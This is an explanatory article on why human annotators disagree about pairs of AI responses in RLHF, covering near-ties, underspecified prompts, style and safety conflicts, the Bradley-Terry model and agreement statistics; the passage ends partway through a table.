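# Ambiguous preference pairs: near-ties, underspecified prompts and conflicting criteria in human feedback on AI responses

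## What does a preference label record, and when is it ambiguous?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on people's judgments of its answers. Its basic unit is the *preference pair*, a prompt with two candidate responses that an annotator compares. Developers rely on comparisons because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one.

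Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better. The responses may be nearly equal in quality. The prompt may have more than one reading, with each response suiting a different one. Or one response may be more helpful and the other safer, so the choice depends on which quality the annotator values more. An evenly divided vote can come from any of these causes, so the split alone doesn't show whether annotators had little preference or strong, opposing ones.

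### How annotators label a pair

A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator reads both, following written instructions, and records a verdict. The form of the verdict varies. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a five-point scale that runs from response A being much better, through a tie, to response B being much better, and an eight-point scale from early work at the AI company Anthropic that has no tie option. Both are *preference-strength scales*, since they record how much better the winner is. The eight-point scale is also a *forced choice*, because the annotator must pick a side. Some projects don't ask for a comparison. Annotators for HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, derive a preference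 from the difference between the two scores.

Most of this detail disappears before training. Lambert notes that even the eight-point answers ended up as a binary signal. Only a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one remain. "Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred that response to the other one, and both may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such labels like the answers in a mathematics dataset, because annotators follow instructions, work under time pressure, and may reward a confident tone even when the answer is false.

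A more basic worry is that the annotator may have had no preference to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual pipeline assumes that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the truth when people disagree. The paper draws on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart gave close to random answers. It also reports experiments on two datasets of human feedback. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. That figure concerns judgments of harm, so it may not hold for choices between two responses. The paper also grants that people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but the pairs of interest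 here are those where neither is.

### How labels train a reward model

A *reward model* is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the reward $r$. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the difference $r_A - r_B$ is the *reward margin*. The standard link between margin and votes is the *Bradley-Terry model*:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

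Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the chance that an annotator prefers A, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A margin of 0 gives a chance of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Because only the difference between the scores matters, adding ten points to both changes nothing, and a single reward means little on its own. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Ernst Zermelo introduced the idea in 1929 to express the playing strengths of competitors, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952.

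Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ to a prompt $x$, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one. It rises to 0.69 if they score the same and 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points lower, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

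Now suppose that several people label the same pair and a share $p$ of them prefer A. Averaged over their votes, the loss is lowest when

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If seven of ten votes favor A, the *win-rate margin* $p - 0.5$ is 0.2 and the best reward margin is about 0.85. If five of ten do, both are zero, whatever the reason for the even vote. The problem is worse if developers take a majority vote first, which Zhang and colleagues describe as standard practice. Training then treats a 6 to 4 vote the same as a 10 to 0 vote, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the reward margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it.

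*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) applies the same loss without a separate reward model. It compares the probability of a response under the model being trained with its probability under a frozen reference model. The response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, multiplied by a constant, and training widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Plain DPO gives every pair equal weight, as Lambert observes, so a label the annotator guessed counts as much as one they were sure of.

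### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest statistic is *raw agreement*, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. It flatters them, since two people tossing coins would agree on half of all forced choices. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each answer. Suppose that two annotators each pick A half the time and agree on 70 pairs out of 100. Chance accounts for 50, so kappa is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

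Correcting for chance can drastically lower an agreement score. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when an assistant should use what it remembers of a user's preferences, two annotators checking the test materials agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgments. Almost all their answers fell into one category, so they would be expected to agree on 97.77% by chance, and kappa was −0.010. The annotators may have been competent, but there were too few exceptions to show whether they would agree on one.

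Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise against reporting percentages alone. They recommend Cohen's kappa for two annotators, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone rates every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when annotators rate different items. On an ordered scale, a weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement between "A much better" and "B much better" more than one between neighbouring answers. Zhang and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.389 on HelpSteer2 and 0.268 on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. Both values are low, but kappa doesn't measure why annotators disagree. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a paper on clinical evaluation, suggests that wide disagreement can point to underspecified prompts or to hazards that only some experts noticed, and it recommends reporting reliability separately for each criterion.

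### Three pairs, ten annotators

The pairs and votes below are invented, to show what different kinds of label can and cannot reveal.

An annotator compares two responses to the prompt "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" Response A is "Water boils at 100 °C (212 °F) at sea level." Response B is "At sea level, water boils at 100 °C, or 212 °F." This pair is a *near-tie*, meaning the responses differ so little in quality that annotators can barely tell which is better. Lambert reproduces a real example that ChatGPT showed him, with two responses very close in content.

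The prompt "Give me a recipe for chips" is *underspecified* because it leaves open what the user wants. Response A explains how to fry thick-cut potatoes twice, which is what a British reader would expect. Response B explains how to slice potatoes paper-thin and fry them until they are crisp, which is what an American reader would expect. Each response is right under one reading of the prompt.

A user writes, "I have three weeks to lose 15 pounds before a wedding. Write me a plan." Response A gives a severe diet that might achieve this. Response B declines to give such a severe diet and offers a gentler plan that will miss the target. This is an *attribute conflict* because A does more of what the user asked but B is safer, so the annotator's choice depends on how they weigh the two.

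Ten annotators label all three pairs under forced choice, and each pair splits 5 to 5. The three records are then identical, with a win-rate margin of zero and raw agreement of 44%, because 20 of the 45 possible combinations of two annotators cast the same vote. If the same ten people could also choose a tie and rate the strength of their preference, their answers might look like this.

| Pair | Forced choice | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
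|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling water | 5–5 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Chips | 5–5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wedding diet | 5–5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

This test separates near-ties from the other ambiguous pairs. Zhang and colleagues apply a similar test to real data. They classify a pair as showing *diverging preferences* if annotators disagree about the winner, but exclude pairs where every annotator chose a tie or a slight preference. By that definition, the chips and wedding diet pairs show diverging preferences, but the boiling water pair doesn't.

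Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average direction of preference on a pair, not what produces it. An even split could mean that every annotator picks a side at random each time, that two camps hold fixed and opposing preferences, or that everyone would have declared a tie but tossed a coin instead.

Asking the same person twice and letting annotators abstain would together tell these three worlds apart. Different annotators disagree half the time in all three, but annotators in fixed camps never contradict themselves, while those who toss a coin do so half the time. The gap between the rate of disagreement and the rate of self-contradiction measures the lasting division. Repeated questions cannot separate random picking from hidden ties, so annotators also need a *tie label* or some other way to abstain.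 The paper tests its theorems only on synthetic data and assumes that people toss a fair coin when they cannot report a tie. Habits such as favouring the longer response would break that assumption and, according to the paper, make forced choices even less informative. Real annotators are also less consistent than the two camps. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

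### What the richer labels leave open

The rows for chips and the wedding diet are the same, and asking everyone again would not distinguish them, because British annotators would still want thick chips and cautious annotators would still reject the severe diet. In Saravanan and colleagues' terms, both pairs are lasting divisions with no hidden ties.

Adding context is one way to tell them apart. If the prompt begins "I live in Leeds", nine of the ten annotators might now choose the thick-cut recipe. If the wedding prompt adds that the user is a healthy adult who knows the risks, one or two annotators may change their votes, but those who disagree about how far an assistant should defer to such a user will still disagree. Measured gains from context are smaller than in the invented Leeds example. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), supplying the missing context for underspecified queries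 raised agreement by about 3 to 5 percentage points among human evaluators and by roughly 3 to 10 among language models acting as judges. Evaluators evidently still disagree often after the context has made the query clear.

The other way is to ask for a rating on each attribute. For the wedding diet prompt, all ten annotators might rate A as more helpful and B as safer, yet split 5 to 5 overall because they prioritize helpfulness and safety differently. For the chips prompt, the two responses would get equal safety ratings, and the annotators would split on helpfulness the same way they split overall.

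Real ratings will rarely be this clear, because annotators can interpret "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Someone who thinks a crash diet helps nobody will rate the gentler plan higher on both counts. Asking the same person again will not reveal the problem, because they can apply their own definition consistently.

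Changing the annotators' instructions would also affect the two pairs differently. Xu and Jurgens note that the same text can be ambiguous under one version of a task and clear under another. Someone has to choose a rule such as "when helpfulness and safety conflict, prefer safety", but once it is in the instructions, most annotators would agree on the wedding diet pair. The rule would not help them agree on the chips pair.

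The kind of split therefore matters to a developer. Kraus and Kroll divide disagreement into noise, which obscures a true label, and signal, which reflects what annotators believe. The boiling water example fits neither category very well, because neither response is truly better and annotators have no conviction about which is. Indifference is appropriate there, and paying for ten more votes would be a waste. In the chips example, the developer needs to decide whose reading to follow, or favor a response that asks the user which dish they mean. The wedding diet example requires a decision about whose priorities should win.

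A reward margin of zero leaves these decisions open, so the language model can produce either response. This harms nobody in the boiling water example. In the chips example, many users will get the wrong recipe. In the wedding diet example, how much risk the assistant will help a user take may depend on whatever else the training favours, perhaps length or a confident tone.

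## Why do annotators disagree about responses of nearly equal quality?

In a near-tie, the gap in quality is smaller than the usual error in an annotator's judgment. One annotator might notice a clumsy phrase in response A and vote for B, while another misses it and votes for A, even though they may have the same idea of a good answer. Either might also vote differently if they compared the same pair again a week later.

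### How agreement falls as the responses get closer

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains what developers assume about annotators when they use the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a true quality $r$, but an annotator perceives $r + b$, where $b$ is that person's error on that response, and votes for whichever response seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the share of annotators who vote for A is exactly $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. Few annotators make an error big enough to reverse the order when the reward margin, $r_A - r_B$, is large, but even a small error can reverse it when the margin is near zero.

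In this version each annotator's error is fixed, so the same person would always give the same answer about a given pair. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the same formula also follows if the error is drawn anew at each judgment.

The formula also gives the chance that two annotators agree. If each picks A with probability $p$, independently of the other, both pick A with probability $p^2$ and both pick B with probability $(1-p)^2$. Therefore

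$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Agreement falls quickly as responses get closer in quality because it depends on the square of the win-rate margin. Two annotators agree 91% of the time at a reward margin of 3, 61% at a margin of 1, and 50.5% at a margin of 0.2, which is barely above chance.

Real agreement rates tend to be fairly low. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among annotators at OpenAI. If every pair had the same reward margin and noise were the only cause of disagreement, those rates would imply margins of about 1.1 and 1.6. These margins are only rough guides, because datasets mix clear pairs with close ones and some disagreement comes from taste.

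*ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that people agreed with an automated judge more often when the judge's scores for two responses were further apart. AI agents rebuilt scientific figures as PowerPoint slides, the judge scored each slide out of 100, and people picked the better of two. The judge and the humans favored the same slide in 46.7% of comparisons where the scores were less than 2 points apart, and in 87.0% where they were at least 10 points apart. The human annotators agreed with each other 59% of the time.

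### How many votes a close comparison needs

More votes can reveal a small difference, but the number required is often impractical. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple rule. Let $\delta$ be the win-rate margin and $n$ the number of votes. The observed win rate has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% significance level, $\delta$ has to be about 3.24 standard errors, which gives

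$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

If one response truly wins 56% of the time, $\delta$ is 0.06 and the comparison needs about 731 votes. Halving $\delta$ quadruples the number of votes needed. The table applies the rule to several reward margins. Its last row is a rough estimate because the approximation is most accurate near an even split.

| Reward margin | Chance of preferring A | Chance that two annotators agree | Votes needed |
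|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 1,060 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 175 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 49 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 13 |

Lee developed the rule to compare two language models over many prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to many annotators voting on one preference pair. A project that collects one to four votes per pair cannot reliably rank its near-ties.

Close contests between models are fairly common too. Lee examined Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Of 34 model pairings with at least 200 non-tie votes, six had a win rate within 10 percentage points of even, and the median pairing among those six needed about 506 votes. Six is a small number to generalize from, but on a similar site for code, 41% of comparisons were that close. Lee dropped all tie votes, so these are best-case figures.

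An inconclusive result does not show that the two sides are equal, though people often read it that way. If one model truly wins 56% of the time and a team collects 100 votes, a significance test will miss the difference nearly four times in five. To support a claim of near-equality, the team has to show that the win rate lies in a narrow range around 50%. An even split of about 385 votes would place it between 45% and 55% with 95% confidence. The team would still not know why the votes were balanced.

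Extra votes help less if annotators share the same habits. Lee calculates that a 55% win rate needs 1,051 independent votes. If the votes have a correlation of just 0.001 with each other, no number is enough, because the shared error never averages out. Lee found almost no such correlation in Chatbot Arena, where visitors rarely vote on the same prompt. The risk is greater when a project shows one pair to a thousand people, since they may all favor long answers.

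### Why two responses from one model are often close

The two responses in a preference pair usually come from the same model, so they tend to be about equally good.

Sun and colleagues work through a case in which the quality of a model's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The difference in quality between two responses, or reward margin, then centers on zero because both come from a distribution with the same average. With $s = 1$, about half of all pairs have a reward margin below 1, and two annotators agree on those pairs at most 61% of the time.

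Annotator skill also matters, and the paper represents it with a number $\beta$. The chance of a correct label is $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the size of the true reward margin. An annotator with $\beta = 0$ is guessing, and one with a very large $\beta$ is almost always right. The share of correct labels depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the spread in quality $s$, so doubling skill raises accuracy as much as doubling the spread. According to the paper, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly when $(\beta s)^2$ is 1, 77.8% when it is 4 and 84.3% when it is 10. These percentages are too low because they correspond to a reward difference with variance $s^2$, whereas the difference between two independent draws has variance $2s^2$. Correcting this raises the 67.5% to 72.5% but doesn't change the trade-off between skill and spread.

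Since skilled annotators are hard to find, the paper proposes widening the gap in quality by having annotators compare responses to *different* prompts. A model answers some prompts better than others, so responses to two different prompts will usually be further apart in quality than two responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues prove that under fairly broad conditions this raises the expected share of correct labels or leaves it unchanged. They assume that quality has a symmetric, single-peaked distribution for each prompt, and that a wider gap makes a correct label more likely, with diminishing returns.

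They then tested the idea with six language models on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, using 40,000 labels in the main experiment. Each reward model picked the best of 500 responses to a new prompt, and a separate "golden" reward model scored the pick. Reward models trained on cross-prompt labels chose better responses than those trained on same-prompt labels. The benefit was greatest when the same-prompt pairs were deliberately close, each made up of the two middle-ranked of ten responses, and smaller when they paired the best of ten with the worst.

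Sun and colleagues also report that randomly sampled pairs were about as close in quality as pairs chosen to be close. This is hard to reconcile with their own normal-distribution example, in which two random responses would be, on average, more than four times as far apart as the fifth- and sixth-ranked of ten. But if the finding holds for real models, ordinary preference datasets contain many near-ties.

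These experiments used scores from the golden reward model instead of human comparisons, and the researchers added errors that became rarer as the gap in scores widened. This assumes that people can compare a poem with an explanation of mortgages as easily as two poems, provided the gap in quality is the same. Real annotators might just choose the response to the more interesting question. Cross-prompt comparison is promising and has a proof to support it, but nobody has tested it with people yet.

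### What near-ties look like in real data

An early attempt to find near-ties in bulk used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons between assistant replies. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on it, shuffling the training order each time. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning the models tended to score the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the annotator's label. Many other averages were close to zero.

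Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, reproduce three of the close pairs.

- A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen reply is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user wants. The mean margin is 0.0027.
- A user wants to buy a men's suit and doesn't know how to start. The chosen reply asks about the price range. The rejected one offers to go through the process and asks for measurements. The mean margin is 0.00019.
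- A user asks about the meaning and themes of *Oliver Twist*. The chosen reply lists several themes, such as the temptations of London. The rejected one talks about homelessness and poverty in general. The mean margin is 0.0.

The running pair is a very clear near-tie. The *Oliver Twist* pair is less convincing, because the replies differ a lot and an English teacher would probably strongly prefer one. A margin near zero shows only that the reward models scored neither reply clearly higher, and people may still have a preference.

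Wang and colleagues checked their margins by asking GPT-4, then a leading model, to label a separate set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original annotators on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, but on only 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero. The researchers also sorted the training data by margin, divided it into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. Margins were around zero in the third and fourth tenths from the bottom, which together made up a fifth of the data. The reward models trained on these tenths were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

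The labels on close pairs still carry some information. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed the labels on the 30% of HH-RLHF pairs with the lowest margins and nearly destroyed the reward signal. Reversing the 30% with the highest margins did far less damage. If annotators had labelled the close pairs at random, reversing those labels would have made no difference on average. At least some of the labels evidently reflect a real preference, though perhaps one too weak for a reward model to learn from those pairs alone.

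### What decides the vote when quality does not

Forced choice requires annotators to pick one of two responses even when they find them equally good. Wu recounts an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by describing differences that did not exist, and nobody mentioned position.

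Evidence of the same habit in people who compare AI responses is weak. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), humans preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time, while three language models acting as judges tended to choose it. The human figure may only reflect random ordering, because shuffling the responses after the vote would produce an even split whatever the annotators' habits. It is also an average over all pairs, so it could hide an effect in the close ones, where position should matter most.

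The evidence on length is clearer. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges, humans chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons. Part of this preference is surely legitimate, since a longer response often contains more of what the user needs. But suppose for illustration that it is all habit. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60.2% preference between otherwise equal responses is equivalent to adding 0.41 to the longer one's score. If the shorter response is better by 3, this lowers its expected share of the vote only from 95% to 93%. If it is better by 0.2, its expected share falls from 55% to 45%, and the worse response wins.

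Length is also harder to neutralize than position. A project can show each response first half the time, so that a preference for the first position adds noise without favoring either response. It can't balance length this way, because a response is equally long in either position. Reward models may come to favor longer responses even when annotators don't. When Wu swapped half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them, the correlation between reward and length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the original labels.

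Evidence on formatting is more indirect. In the slide experiment, the agents worked with either a general programming library or specialized slide-making tools. The specialized tools stripped out the connectors that let a user edit a diagram easily, but human raters still preferred the slides made with them in four of five matchups. Fan and colleagues conclude that people reward the rendered image. Raters could likewise reward neat headings and bullet points in a chat response, though slides are much more visual.

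None of these studies isolates near-ties, so the size of each effect in close pairs has to be inferred from the model. It is safe to infer that each effect is larger in close pairs, because a fixed influence changes more votes when annotators have little other reason to prefer one response.

### Annotators who reverse themselves

The same annotator can vote differently when asked to repeat a comparison, so some errors are temporary. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They favored the same response 68.0% of the time, and less often when they had first called it only slightly better. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower.

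The formula for agreement between two people also applies to one person who judges the same pair twice, afresh each time. A repeat rate of 68% corresponds to $p = 0.8$, or a reward margin of about 1.4. The researchers had chosen responses that differed substantially, and the participants were judging answers to their own questions. The repeat rate for near-ties would presumably be lower.

Wu's main experiment tested whether annotators notice when their choice is reversed. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which wrongly describes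 Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The experiment gives a good reason to distrust annotators' explanations, since people can defend a choice they never made. It doesn't show that 91% of the original choices reflected no real preference. The explanation page showed only one response, so participants had to remember the other, and some may have trusted the website over their own memory. Some explanations even drew on the response that the person had really chosen.

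### Seeing no difference and having no settled preference

An annotator can waver between two responses because the difference is too small for them to notice. For example, if one of two proofs contains a subtle error, a mathematician would choose the other every time, while a layperson would guess. But an annotator can also notice everything relevant and still have no stable view of which response is better.

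Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable views in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rate AI responses, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers matched very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a match as inconsistent if the ratings were at least 15 points apart. They found inconsistency in 19.9% of 683 matches in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms.

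In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and response were identical each time, so the annotator could not have overlooked a difference. The researchers sorted these cases by likely cause and classed 25 as *non-attitudes*, meaning that the person had no real preference to report. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 were *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One annotator gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on another. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and the last looked like a genuine view that had not yet settled.

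Those proportions describe only ratings that changed by 15 points or more, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all annotations. The sorting also depends on the researchers' view of what a person could reasonably care about, since they put every inconsistency on generic content in the non-attitude group. An annotator who uses a 100-point scale erratically might still choose consistently between two responses shown side by side.

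Wording also affected ratings. PluriHarms compared ratings of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of them differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in other technical language. That person may have had an unsettled view, or may not have understood the jargon. Inattention could also explain inconsistencies, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that they persisted among people who passed attention checks. The errors didn't cancel out, because the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average.

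Some economists and statisticians would treat a wavering choice as a weak preference. On this view, if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, that share fairly measures how much they favor A, and a reward model can learn from it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences when the choice varies because the person weighs legitimate considerations differently. They reject it for non-attitudes, where the person has no preference to measure, and for choices that change with the wording or order of the question.

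Repeating a vote can't show whether annotators missed the difference between two responses or were undecided about which was better, since both lead to reversals, but changing the conditions can. More time, a fact-checking tool or an expert annotator should move votes on the flawed proof towards the correct one. Extra expertise would do little to settle votes on the answer about Kanye, but telling annotators whether to value neutrality or directness probably would help. The boiling water pair should stay split under either treatment, because annotators can already see how the two sentences differ and have no reason to prefer either.

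## How much disagreement comes from underspecified prompts and differences of taste?

Annotators also disagree about responses that are easy to tell apart. They may interpret the prompt differently, or interpret it the same way but prefer different answers. Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how often this happens. They examined pairs with split votes and tried to identify why the annotators disagreed.

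### How often preferences diverge

Developers usually publish one combined label for each pair, which hides any disagreement. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two existing datasets and released them. Most of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots.

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs, each with four annotators. Each annotator either declares a tie or picks a winner and says whether it is significantly or only slightly better. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators. The researchers treated a one-point difference between an annotator's scores for the two responses as a slight preference and any larger difference as a significant one.

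Preferences diverged in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, meaning that annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Agreement was low, with weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. These kappas use quadratic weights, so on a five-point scale a disagreement between the two extremes counts sixteen times as much as one between neighbouring answers.

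The number of annotators affects the chance of a dissenting vote, and scoring two responses separately is a different task from comparing them, so we can't conclude that MultiPref's prompts are more divisive.

The rule also counts a pair as diverging when only one side has a strong preference, such as when three annotators call A significantly better and the fourth slightly prefers B. Zhang and colleagues also counted the pairs in which each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. In the test sets, they found 74 of these among the 178 diverging pairs in MultiPref and 69 among the 147 in HelpSteer2. These are the clearest cases of strong disagreement, and they make up about 15% of all test pairs in MultiPref and 12% in HelpSteer2.

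### Ten causes of a split vote

To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. The table shows how often each cause appeared. Each column adds up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Responses follow different readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
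| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Model capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

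One of the underspecified prompts is "Pretend you are a postgresql server." PostgreSQL is a database program that replies to typed commands. One response is written in character, as a server introducing itself and describing how robust and scalable it is. The other agrees to pretend, then shows the program's command prompt and the question "Now what?" A user who wants a character sketch will prefer the first response, since the second has hardly started one, while a user who wants to practice typing commands will prefer the second, since the first gives them nowhere to type. The prompt doesn't specify which the user wants, so annotators can vote for either response without making a mistake.

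Style caused disagreement more often than underspecification did. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response used 356 words and the other 53. Some annotators want a list of considerations, while others want a quick answer. Annotators also disagreed about format, such as the use of headings and lists, and about complexity, or how much knowledge a response should assume, as in two explanations of Schrödinger's cat.

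Style preferences and underspecification are hard to separate. If the person asking about Schrödinger's cat had mentioned being fourteen, annotators might have agreed on the simpler explanation. *Contextualized Evaluations* treats the user's expertise and the desired length, format and level of detail as missing context. It used GPT-4o, then a leading model, to classify 3,580 queries from five datasets, allowing more than one label per query. Only 2% were ambiguous in the narrow sense, like "What is a transformer?", but 18% lacked essential information, 19% asked for an opinion and 76% were open-ended.

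Underspecified prompts account for about a fifth of disagreement under the narrow definition. If verbosity and complexity also count, the share is between 38% and 68% of diverging pairs in MultiPref, depending on how much the causes overlap.

Disagreements over aesthetic taste are harder to explain by missing context. One user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and both responses were nonsense verse about beans. The request was already clear. Annotators could know much more about the user and still disagree about which poem is better.

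### Is most of the disagreement free of error?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from factors such as underspecification and style, and that this challenges the usual assumption that disagreement is noise. The errors in their table, at 14% and 24%, are mistakes in the responses. For example, on a question about finding a generator, a special kind of number in modular arithmetic, one response recommends Pollard's rho algorithm and the other the Sieve of Eratosthenes, but neither algorithm finds a generator. The table has no category for annotators who misread a response, lost concentration or guessed. These figures therefore don't measure how often annotators made mistakes, and they support the conclusion less than they seem to.

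The researchers also assigned the causes afterwards, by reading the responses and looking for a difference that could explain the split. Most pairs differ in length or layout, so a careful reader will usually find one. The study didn't include a comparison group of pairs on which annotators agreed, so it doesn't show that length causes disagreement. If 38% of those pairs also differed noticeably in length, the verbosity figure would explain very little.

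Even the people who designed the categories often disagreed about how to apply them. Three of the authors labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. These scores are respectable for such a fuzzy task, but a different team could easily get different percentages. The samples are also small enough that a true rate of 20% could be measured as anything from about 10% to 30%.

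The filter excluded pairs on which everyone chose a tie or a slight preference, where chance should matter most. The conclusion therefore applies only to disagreements in which at least one person had a significant preference. In the conclusion's favor, someone who marks a response as significantly better is probably not choosing at random.

Still, chance alone could produce a disagreement rate like Zhang and colleagues' 39%, without any differences of taste. The repeat votes in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested that people pick their usual favorite about 80% of the time. If four annotators share a favorite and each picks it 80% of the time, at least one will dissent on 59% of pairs. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues' annotators could declare ties and the filter removed the mildest disagreements.

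Kraus and Kroll make a similar point about subjective tasks in general. They argue that some disagreement is always noise, so not every answer is equally valid.

The study shows that most diverging pairs give annotators a reasonable ground for disagreeing, but it doesn't show whether they disagreed for that reason. If some annotators have a lasting taste for short answers, they should choose them consistently. MultiPref annotators labelled about 225 pairs each on average, which should be enough to look for such habits, and Xu and Jurgens cite several studies that found stable biases in individual annotators on other language tasks. If the disagreement comes from an underspecified prompt, supplying the missing context should reduce it.

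### What happens when annotators get the missing context

*Contextualized Evaluations* reports this test, which began with 1,881 queries that three language models all judged to need more context. The models wrote about nine follow-up questions per query, along with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might be whether the user has hypertension, with "yes" as a possible answer. People who checked a sample of the questions considered about three quarters of them important.

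The researchers then compared three pairs of models on 100 queries each. Three people judged every pair of responses in each of three conditions: neither the models nor the evaluators had the context, only the evaluators had it, or both had it. The table gives the average share of judgments that matched the majority verdict.

| Models compared | No context | Evaluators have context | Models and evaluators have context |
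|---|---|---|---|
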